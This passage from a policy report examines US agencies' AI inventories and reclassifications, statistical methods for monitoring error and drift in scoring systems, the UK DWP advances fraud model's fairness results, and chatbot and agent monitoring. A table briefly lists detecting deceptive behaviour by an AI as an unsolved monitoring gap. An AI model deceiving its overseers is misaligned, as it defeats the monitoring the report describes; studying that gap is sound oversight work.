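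Agencies could also comply by reclassifying a use so that it no longer counted as high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one laboratory. That may well have been right, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot, although a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing.

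Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS), neither replied to FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. DHS had been partly shut down for more than 50 days by then. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. FedScoop's survey does not provide a compliance rate, because it gave no totals and relied partly on agencies' own statements.

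DHS posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had moved a licence-plate tool, in use since September 2025, back to pilot status. ICE also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". It gave no reason, so readers cannot tell whether ICE had reduced its use of the tool or only changed the label.

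ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate, on a scale of one to five, how likely migrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE gave no public reason, and the decision may have been unrelated to the deadline. DHS did not disclose in the update what safeguards it had applied between April and July to the uses that previously lacked them.

The Small Business Administration paused all its AI in March 2025 to check compliance with new executive orders and the new administration's priorities, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The pause shows that an agency can stop using AI on a large scale, although no system failure prompted it. More than a year later, the pause still covered all but seven pilot or pre-pilot projects because the agency was still revising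 its policies. The agency published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not determine why it had not published earlier ones, citing missing records and staff turnover.

### What three years of inventories show

The most detailed evidence comes from *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), which compares the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. These grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611. Because the entries had no stable identification numbers, the researchers matched them by number or title where they could, scored the remaining pairs for similarity, and reviewed the likely matches by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, and compared answers only where the rules required an answer in both years.

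In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety. A year later, 44 of these, or about one in six, were no longer classed as high-impact. Agencies placed 16 in the category "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", which requires a written reason, and 28 in "not high-impact", which doesn't require one. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

OMB had merged two categories into one and shortened its list of presumed uses, so some of the moves may reflect the new rules. But Friedler and Selbst found that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI. The written reasons agencies did give were often generic. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which restated the definition, for all 32 of its "presumed" uses.

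A change of category also changes what the public can see about a use. In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, fail-safes, training and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. They had to answer the monitoring question in both years for only 26 of the matched uses, so the inventories cannot show whether monitoring improved across the government.

The study found that 102 deployed high-impact entries, or 44.9 percent, had no answer to the question about potential impacts. Of these, 94 came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and the study used the central files as they stood in April 2026. The VA later posted its own update. FedScoop reported that the department had completed nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others to "pre-deployment" or "retired", a total that matches the 94 blanks. If those 94 were all of the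 VA's deployed high-impact uses, only eight of the 133 entries from other agencies, or 6 percent, lacked an answer.

The headline figure therefore mainly reflects late paperwork at one department, the VA. So does the study's finding that only 18.1 percent of high-impact uses reported established training for staff. The VA left that question blank too, and without its entries the share rises to about 31 percent. The update still does not show whether the VA was compliant on 3 April, because a completed field does not show when the work was done.

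A completed field also doesn't show that the work was done well. Das and colleagues quote the entry for a DHS tool that screened job applicants' résumés, according to which potential impacts "will be identified" during an impact assessment, although the tool was already in use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes a similar gap in the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers use to identify people by face or fingerprint. ICE answered that it had sufficient monitoring protocols but gave no results. It also stated that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of DHS operates. GAO had found in February that the DHS inventory contained the required information, but that finding did not cover the accuracy of any system.

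### Reclassification and waivers since the deadline

Many decisions to class a use as not high-impact depend on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, applied this phrase to hiring. Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that OPM advised agencies that AI for evaluating applicants or reviewing files before a job offer is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's review is the basis for the decision. OPM wanted to help agencies it considered "overly cautious".

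M-25-21 does not accept just any human involvement as enough, and OPM did not argue otherwise. Its reasoning holds for an official who reads the application and would notice a bad recommendation. But an official with 300 applications and a ranked list may read only the top 20, in which case the AI has decided the outcome for the other 280. An agency would have to monitor how officials use the tool to find out which is happening, and M-25-21 no longer requires that monitoring once the agency has classed the tool as not high-impact.

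Anex-Ries told Alder that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can summarise candidates and recommend them for a job, which obviously affects the decision, without being subject to the safeguards. OPM reminded agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit them from adopting a tool.

Agencies have used waivers much less than reclassification, at least in public. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found that 17 of 20 published compliance plans described a process for granting waivers, but that no agency had confirmed approving one. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the minimum practices did not apply.

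DHS has since given itself a much broader power. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers never expire and require neither independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices nor notice to Congress or the public.

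A waiver under the directive must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. DHS therefore cannot use one to avoid OMB's conditions, such as annual certification, for waiving a minimum practice. It can waive the department's own bans unless a law or government-wide policy also forbids the use. Wilkinson does not report that DHS has used this new power.

### How much discretion agencies should have

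Federal agencies argue for flexible rules partly because their AI systems differ so much, with uses ranging from detecting invasive bullfrogs to estimating veterans' risk of suicide. Friedler and Selbst argue that guidance for all of these systems must be general enough to fit each one. A fixed monthly sample might be excessive for one tool and far too small for another. Langevin, who criticises the current rules, agrees that agencies need room to judge the risks of their own work.

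Stopping a system can also do harm. The VA's REACH VET program uses predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If the program works and lacks only a finished impact assessment, switching it off could lead to deaths. An agency needs a lawful way to keep such a system running while it finishes the assessment, and a waiver with a written reason provides one. OMB and OPM both stress that excessive caution has drawbacks too. People wait longer for services when agencies put low-risk tools through procedures meant for dangerous ones.

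Critics reply that agencies can decide whether the safeguards apply at all, as well as how to carry them out. The results are inconsistent even within one department. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues found that one Justice Department office had classed it as high-impact and another had not. Different missions can hardly explain this, since both entries describe the same kind of score.

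Discretion also favours agencies with more staff. Langevin notes that DHS has an established review structure, while the small federal agency that supervises offenders in the community was still developing its procedures for waivers and high-impact AI. Agencies could learn from each other, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four large ones, including DHS and the VA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Their policies did not require it, so later buyers might never learn about useful contract terms or testing requirements. All four agreed to change this.

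Stricter wording alone would not solve the problem. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that earlier federal AI rules had required. But the critics are right that agencies currently have to explain the least when a use leaves the top category, which is when the public can no longer see its safeguards. Das and colleagues propose that whenever a use moves into or out of that category, its entry should give the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. Agencies could still choose their own monitoring methods. Under this proposal, they would have had to write 44 short explanations for the matched uses that left the top category in 2025.

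## Measuring error and drift in systems that score or classify

M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI but leaves them to decide how many cases to check and what result should worry them. For a system that produces a score or a category, agencies can use statistics to answer both questions fairly well, provided they can find out which of their decisions were wrong.

The benefits office checked only that its software was running, which Rao and colleagues call operational monitoring. It did no functionality monitoring, their term for checking whether a system still works as intended.

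### From a logged decision to an error rate

To measure its errors, the office has to log, for each claim, the data the model received, the score, the model's version, the refusal threshold that day and the clerk's decision. A checker later establishes the verified outcome from separate evidence. In the payroll case, the checker would have to ask claimants or employers for payslips, because anyone who relied on the same wage feed as the model would see the same doubled pay and agree with the refusal. The error rate is the share of checked decisions that were wrong.

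The error rate depends heavily on which decisions the office counts, so a supplier and a critic could quote very different rates for the same month and both be right. Suppose the office correctly refuses 1,800 invalid claims a month. Before the payroll change, its 160 wrongful refusals were 2 percent of valid claims, 1.6 percent of all decisions and about 8 percent of refusals. Afterwards, the 640 wrongful refusals were 8 percent of valid claims, 6.4 percent of all decisions and 26 percent of refusals.

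Verified outcomes often arrive late. A refused claimant may take months to appeal, and officials can check a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend only after the prisoner has been free for some time. Some outcomes never arrive because the decision prevents them. If ICE detained a migrant because of a high Hurricane Score, nobody could learn whether that person would have absconded. If a clinician contacts a veteran whom REACH VET flagged and the veteran survives, the prediction may have been wrong or the contact may have helped. Refusals that claimants don't appeal are easier to check, because the office could review those cases and find the right answer.

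The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already checks benefit claims for fraud and error, though not to monitor a model. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP examines statistical samples of claims for five or six benefits a year. The samples covered benefits that made up 91 percent of its benefit spending in 2025–26. DWP estimated that it had overpaid 8.5 percent of spending on Universal Credit, and that official errors had led to underpayments of £1.2 billion across all its benefits. An annual figure for a whole benefit is too late and too broad to reveal a fault in one model, but a department that can check claims this way could also check a model's decisions.

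Careful checkers can disagree about how to classify an error. When claimants misreport income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error. The National Audit Office would count these as official errors because DWP already holds the correct information. DWP estimated that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 by failing to consider income from other benefits. A monitoring team should write down its definitions before it starts counting. Otherwise, its error rate may change because errors are being labelled differently.

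### Errors among the people nobody checks

Suppose a fraud model flags 500 of the 10,000 claims it scores, and investigators find that 200 of those 500 are fraudulent. The office can report that 40 percent of the flags were right. It has learned nothing about the other 9,500 claims, so the model may have caught nearly all the fraud or only a small part of it. If fraudsters find a method that the model misses, the 40 percent figure may not change.

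The selective-outcome problem arises when an office learns the right answers only for the cases its own system selected. It affects training as well as monitoring. Smart Check, for example, was trained only on cases from past investigations. If an office retrains a model only on cases the model flagged, the model cannot learn from the ones it missed.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. If staff examine 400 of the 9,500 unflagged claims and find eight fraudulent ones, the best estimate is that the model missed 190, or about half of the fraud. A sample this small leaves a wide margin of error (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 370), but the office previously had no estimate.

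The checkers must not see the score, because someone who knows that the model scored a claim as safe will probably look less hard and find less, which makes the model seem better than it is. The office should therefore put flagged and randomly chosen claims in one queue, with the same instructions for both.

In this example, random checks would burden 392 honest people whom staff had no reason to suspect. The burden is small if the office can use records it already holds, and larger if claimants have to find documents or wait for money. Random checks of refusals are easier to justify, since a claimant who has already been refused can only gain from a second look.

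### Drift in inputs and scores

Verified outcomes take time to arrive, so offices also track things they can measure the same day. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band at launch (e, for expected) with the share now (a, for actual). The index is the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm.

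| Score band | Share at launch (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Analysts customarily start to worry when the index reaches 0.1, so a result of 0.063 would not usually concern them. Yet the share of cases in the high band has grown by half. If the office refuses everyone in that band, it now refuses 3,000 of every 10,000 claims instead of 2,000. The index would be the same whether the extra 1,000 refusals were mistakes or correct decisions about a new group of ineligible claimants.

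The payroll fault would have been even harder to detect. The office's refusals rose from 19.6 to 24.4 percent of claims. If the index used only two bands, above and below the refusal threshold, it would be about 0.013, even though wrongful refusals had quadrupled.

Errors can rise while the index stays the same. If a new law makes students eligible for a benefit, the same students will apply with the same data and get the same scores, but refusing them will now be wrong. The index can also cross 0.1 without any harm, for instance when a factory closes and the office receives many claims from people whom the model scores accurately.

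The index is more useful when analysts calculate it for individual inputs. Recorded wages for people paid through the payroll company would have shifted sharply in the month of the change, and somebody could have asked why. The calculation takes little computing and needs no verified outcomes, so an office can run it every day and treat a jump as a reason to check more cases.

### How many cases to check

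Suppose another office makes 2,000 decisions a week and a fault raises its wrongful refusals from 2 to 4 percent of all decisions, or from 40 to 80 a week. If the office checks 50 random decisions a week, it will find an average of one error a week before the fault and two afterwards. But even without a fault, it would find two or more errors in about one week in four, so it has to combine results from more than one week.

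How long this takes depends on which mistakes the office will tolerate. A common choice is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80 percent chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real rise to 4 percent. The test is one-sided because the office is looking only for an increase. The usual approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 391

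The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. A batch of 391 cases would contain about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the office would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more. Checking the batch takes about eight weeks at 50 cases a week, or two weeks at 200. Over the eight weeks, the fault adds about 320 wrongful refusals.

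Larger faults take much less evidence to detect. The payroll fault raised wrongful refusals from 2 to 8 percent of valid claims, and checking about 70 valid claims would be enough to detect it with the same error risks.

An office worried only about wrongful refusals can also save effort by checking only refusals. If it normally refuses 20 percent of claims, wrongful refusals make up 10 percent of its refusals before the fault and about 18 percent afterwards, so it could detect the change with about 100 checks instead of 391. However, it would learn nothing about people it wrongly paid, and it would still need to mix in some approved claims so that the checkers could not guess the original decision.

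Monitoring by group is much slower. If a group makes up 10 percent of cases, a random sample of 50 a week includes about five of its members, and the office needs 78 weeks instead of eight to detect the same rise within that group. Checking an extra 50 cases a week from the group brings this back to eight weeks but doubles the work.

The office must then weight the results. Suppose that a tenth of claimants belong to the group but supply half of the checked cases, and that the error rate is 4 percent in the group and 2 percent elsewhere. A simple average of the checked cases gives 3 percent, but the true rate is 2.2 percent. Monitoring more groups also produces more false alarms. If the office tests ten separate groups, each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent.

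### Adding up the evidence case by case

With a fixed test, the office must wait for a full batch before drawing a conclusion. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, updates after every checked case. For the same rates of 2 and 4 percent, the office starts a running total at zero. It adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, for each error, and ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.021, for each correct decision. The office resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches 4.

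Each error therefore raises the total by as much as about 34 correct decisions lower it. At an error rate of 2 percent, or one error in 50 cases, the total tends to fall back towards zero. At 4 percent, or one in 25, it tends to rise. Six errors in quick succession are enough to set off the alarm. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of correct decisions cannot hide a later fault.

The choice of alarm level is a trade-off between speed and false alarms:

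| Alarm level | Average cases needed to detect a rise to 4% | Average cases between false alarms | At 50 checks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 260 | about 2,500 | Detection in 5 weeks, a false alarm every year |
| 4 | about 380 | about 7,800 | Detection in 8 weeks, a false alarm every 3 years |
| 5 | about 500 | about 22,400 | Detection in 10 weeks, a false alarm every 8 or 9 years |

These are approximations that ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last error usually carries the total past the alarm level. Actual detection takes a little longer, and false alarms are rarer.

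The chart detects the rise somewhat sooner than the fixed test. If the office tested one batch of 391 after another, it would also have a false alarm about every 7,800 cases. But it would need about 490 cases on average to detect the rise, because a fifth of the batches would miss it, and more if the fault began in the middle of a batch. The chart has a bigger advantage when the fault is large. If the error rate jumped to 8 percent, the chart would reach 4 after little more than 100 cases, while the fixed test would still need a full batch.

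The best alarm level depends on what the office does in response to an alarm. If it only checks another 200 cases, one false alarm a year is worth accepting to detect faults three weeks sooner. A higher level makes more sense if every alarm interrupts the service. The accountable official should decide, because choosing a level means weighing harm to claimants against cost.

### Working with late and missing outcomes

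All these calculations assume that the office eventually has an answer for every checked case. When answers are late, it should group errors by the week it made the decisions, not the week it discovered the errors. Suppose that, in the past, 30 percent of the wrongful refusals that were eventually discovered were found within a month. If a new group of decisions shows 12 wrongful refusals after a month, the office can expect about 40 in the end. This estimate will be too low if discoveries slow down, for example because the checkers have a backlog.

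When some people don't answer, the office can at least calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. Suppose it tries to check 400 refusals but cannot reach 100 of the claimants, and that 30 of the other 300 refusals were wrong. The error rate among the people it reached is 10 percent. The rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 7.5 percent to 32.5 percent, depending on how many of the 100 unchecked refusals were wrong. Refused claimants who have moved or lost their phone may well differ from those who answer, so reporting only the 10 percent would overstate how much the office knows.

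Statisticians can also estimate current errors from older verified cases, provided that nothing has changed except the mix of people. For example, if the share of claimants with several employers doubled, an analyst could predict the new rate of wrongful refusals by reweighting the old results for each group, without checking any new claims. This method would have missed the payroll fault, because that fault changed what the data meant.

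Error estimates based on the model's own confidence have a similar weakness. If a model gives each of 100 refused claimants a 95 percent chance of being ineligible, and its probabilities have been reliable so far, about five of the refusals should be wrong. But a model that counts someone's pay twice will give wrong answers with high confidence, so the estimate is least reliable when the model has a fault, which is when the office most needs it.

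A second automated checker is more promising if people check its results. The office could run it on all 2,000 weekly decisions and have staff verify a random 100. If the checker flags errors in 5 percent of decisions, but the sample shows that this is one percentage point too high, the corrected estimate is 4 percent. This estimate can be more precise than one from the small sample alone when the checker's results usually match the staff's.

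These methods help little when the decision prevents the outcome, as with detention. A random test would mean releasing people whom officials consider risky, which is hard to defend. Analysts can sometimes compare strict and lenient officials instead. If cases are assigned to officials more or less by chance, outcomes for people released by lenient officials are evidence about similar people detained by strict ones. The comparison is misleading if the lenient officials are also better at choosing whom to release.

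Official guidance lags behind these methods. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the main challenges in monitoring, and treat the best frequency of checks and the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as open questions.

### The UK model for benefit advances

DWP has published unusually detailed results for a live fraud model. Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, up to the full amount they expect to receive. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. A machine learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and an employee reviews the high-risk requests before payment. According to DWP's fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), this was the only machine learning model the department had deployed at scale.

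The design handles selective outcomes in roughly the right way. DWP sends the same employees a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk. The employees see no risk rating and do not know that a referral came from the model. DWP used these checks to calculate that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample.

That figure is hard to interpret. DWP describes the random sample as high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample is high-risk, its fraud rate must be at least half the high-risk rate, so the model could be at most twice as effective. DWP must therefore have weighted the sample or meant something else by "equal proportions", but it does not say which in the assessment, or give the fraud rates behind the ratio. If 5 percent of all requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times as effective would be right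 in 14.5 percent of its referrals and would send honest people for review in the other 85.5 percent.

DWP also compared how likely the model was to refer people in different groups, and how likely those referrals were to be "correct", using one randomly chosen request per claimant. It expressed each figure as a ratio to that of a comparison group and, following a common rule of thumb, called a difference notable if the ratio fell outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25.

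| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
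| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate of people aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1 percent of the data. Because the rate for the older group cannot exceed 100 percent, the rate for people aged 35 to 44, which DWP did not publish, must have been at most about 2 percent.

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is stronger evidence of a fault. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those referrals was correct. Needless referrals must therefore have been more than 2.8 times as common in the older group. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

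DWP treated a result as good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1, reasoning that a group with more fraudulent requests should have more referrals. But a group can pass this test and still get more needless referrals than another group. Couples passed because both of their ratios were below 1. Suppose the model refers 2 percent of requests from single claimants and 40 percent of those referrals are correct. Out of 10,000 requests from each group, single claimants would have 120 needless referrals and couples, at DWP's ratios, would have about 150, even though the model refers couples less often.

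The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and employees refused the advance after a referral about as often for both groups. This could happen if requests from non-UK nationals were fraudulent more often and the model targeted them well. It could also happen if the model over-referred non-UK nationals and employees were stricter with them. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the advance, but a refusal does not verify that the request was fraudulent. An honest applicant who could not produce a document in time might count as a successful detection.

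DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running. It argued that a person makes every decision, and that honest applicants whom the model refers wait a median of one extra day for their money. It also pointed out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so fraudulent requests can resemble honest ones from a particular group. This may explain some extra referrals, but they are no less of a burden on the honest people in that group, some of whom may wait much longer than the median.

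The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* stated more bluntly that the model over-referred non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over. It also reported estimated savings of £4.4 million since May 2022, a small sum for a department that spends more than £300 billion a year on benefits and pensions.

In December 2025 DWP's top official told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had led to the rejection of about 7,000 high-risk requests in three years, as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The official also credited wider improvements in controls with indirectly preventing much more fraud. DWP's estimate of fraud in advances went from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, but these ranges overlap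 too much to establish that fraud fell, let alone that the model caused a fall. DWP publishes a ratio based on its random sample but no fraud rate, and the official conceded that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of requests is fraudulent.

DWP released these results only after a long dispute. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had reported no immediate concerns without publishing the analysis. The charity later obtained an internal version under freedom of information law, and Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights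 at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". The disparities are real, but a disparity in referrals is not enough on its own to distinguish bias from a real difference in fraud.

In the published assessment, DWP measured only one characteristic protected by equality law, age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others but uses the answers only if at least 70 percent of a group respond. Too few of the people the model rated high-risk responded. The rule guards against misleading results, but it means the assessment can't show whether the model treats people differently by sex, race or disability. A better approach would be to ask a random sample of applicants for this information and follow up with those who don't reply.

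The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reached a more favourable conclusion in August 2026. Its report *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) accepts that DWP's safeguards are effective, partly because nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The evidence the IMA saw is classified. A model can still be biased against migrants without using nationality, as the first version of Smart Check was.

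Members of Parliament have also found it hard to get figures. In October 2026 one asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals had been upheld, and how the results differed between groups. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave none of these figures and did not mention the advances model. The reply may be literally accurate if DWP does not count an employee's review before payment as a fraud investigation.

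DWP is now testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Again, staff will make all the decisions. DWP will need blind checks on claims the model does not select to measure what it misses. DWP will also need the actual error rates, as well as the ratios, to compare groups.

### Staff and budget

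Most of the cost of measuring errors is paying experienced caseworkers to check cases. If an independent check takes two hours, 50 checks a week need about three full-time staff and 200 need about twelve, compared with the 36 clerks the benefits office would need to replace its model entirely. The office can keep the cost down by checking 50 cases a week normally and 200 when the CUSUM total rises or an input drifts. The CUSUM chart works at any rate of checking because it counts cases.

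The checkers need to know benefits law and be able to contact claimants and employers, but they do not need to understand machine learning. A statistician has to design the sample, weight the results and set up the chart, which is a part-time job for one system once it is running. A data engineer has to make sure the logs are complete and each decision can be matched to a model version. All of them should report to someone other than the manager whose targets depend on the model.

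Such people are hard to find, and Rao and colleagues name hiring staff with AI skills as a difficulty across all types of monitoring. Large departments have less excuse for a shortage. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP planned to spend around £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, and that it was analysing the fairness of the advances model every week. The National Audit Office found that about 6,000 people were reviewing Universal Credit claims by March 2025 and had completed 1.15 million reviews. If 1% of those reviews were of randomly chosen claims, done without sight of any score, DWP would have 11,500 verified outcomes.

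## Monitoring chatbots, drafting tools and agents

A checker can work out whether a claimant was wrongly refused, because the claimant was either eligible or not. Text is harder to judge. Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot to its website, and a claimant asks whether a weekend job will affect his payments. Dozens of answers would be acceptable, and one whose every sentence is accurate could still cost him money if it omits the deadline for reporting the job. The office therefore has to decide what a good answer must contain before it can count the chatbot's bad answers.

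The chatbot can also answer the same question differently from one hour to the next. Its answers can change permanently if a colleague edits the web pages it draws on or if the supplier updates the model, so contracts should require suppliers to give notice of updates.

With an agent, the office also has to check a chain of actions. An agent that handles changes of address might read a letter, find the claimant's record, edit it and send a confirmation. The confirmation can look correct even if the agent opened another person's record first. If a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will complete only about 90 percent of tasks without a mistake.

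### NIST's six categories of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of live AI systems into six categories. The table applies them to the benefits office's chatbot and gives a gap or obstacle that the researchers found in each category.

| Category | Question | Example for the chatbot | Gap or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of answers that experts judge correct | Too few reliable right answers to compare with |
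| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Outages, delays and cost per question | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether claimants understand the answers | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract personal data | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI |
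| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether stored chats meet privacy law | Complicated and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether fewer eligible people claim | No settled measures of benefit |

The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the 87 papers. Human factors took up a larger share of the comments than of the papers, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the subject is underexplored. Operations and compliance got relatively little attention in both. Participants also complained that they had no standards to monitor against, so an office has to put together its own methods.

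### Test questions and expert review

The cheapest way to notice a change is to ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions every day and compare its answers with a key written by benefits experts. The office should ask each question several times a day. Suppose an update raises the chance of a wrong answer to one question from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5. If the office asks once a day, it will wait five days on average for a wrong answer. If it asks five times a day, it has a 67 percent chance of getting one on the first day.

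Asking a hundred questions five times a day produces 500 answers, so software has to do most of the comparing, for example by checking that an answer contains the current earnings limit. If an error rate of 1 in 50 is normal, about ten of the 500 answers will be wrong even when nothing has changed, so the office should look for questions that fail repeatedly.

The test covers only questions that somebody thought of, and staff or the supplier can improve the answers to those questions without improving the rest. The office should therefore keep some questions secret and regularly add new ones from real conversations. It should also keep the answer key up to date. If the earnings limit rises in April and nobody updates the key, a chatbot that gives the old limit will keep passing.

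Experts who read a random sample of real conversations can find problems that nobody anticipated. They need the source material as well as the chatbot's text, because they can't spot an omission by reading the answer alone. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), cites a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, who found fabricated or false content at a rate of 1.5 percent and omissions of relevant information at a rate of 3.5 percent. They considered 44 percent of the fabrications and 17 percent of the omissions serious enough to affect a patient's care if left uncorrected. Serious errors of the two types were therefore about equally common, and a reviewer without a record of the consultation would have missed about half of them.

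Expert review is slow to find rare dangers. If one conversation in 500 contains seriously harmful advice and experts read 50 a week, they will find a harmful one about every ten weeks. The office can read extra conversations on risky topics, such as deadlines and debts, as long as it keeps these separate from the random sample when it calculates an error rate. Reviewers will see claimants' private details, so the office has to restrict who reads the conversations and remove names where it can.

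### A second model as grader

A language model can grade every conversation for a small fraction of the cost of an expert. The office gives it the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and asks for a score. Before trusting the scores, the office should have experts grade a few hundred of the same answers without seeing the model's scores.

How often a grader agrees with experts is a misleading measure of its performance. Suppose experts find that 10 of 100 answers are bad. A grader that approves everything agrees with them 90 percent of the time but finds none of the bad answers. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The grader that approves everything has a kappa of 0. A grader that flags ten answers, five of them correctly, also agrees with the experts 90 percent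 of the time, but its kappa is 0.44.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, which compares pairs of chatbot answers, every model's raw agreement with people was at least 33 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The best model had 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Part of this gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. With no ties, 85 percent agreement on a choice between two answers would normally mean a kappa of about 0.7.

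Their other results are more useful to an office choosing a grader. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether graders can recognise objectively correct answers. A grader that does well on someone else's questions may therefore not do well on questions about benefits. Two models gave almost the same verdicts every time but clearly favoured answers in one position, so a consistent grader can still be wrong. The office can avoid this bias by having the grader score one answer at a time. It should also choose a grader from a different model family than the chatbot's, because graders favour text they generated themselves, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes.

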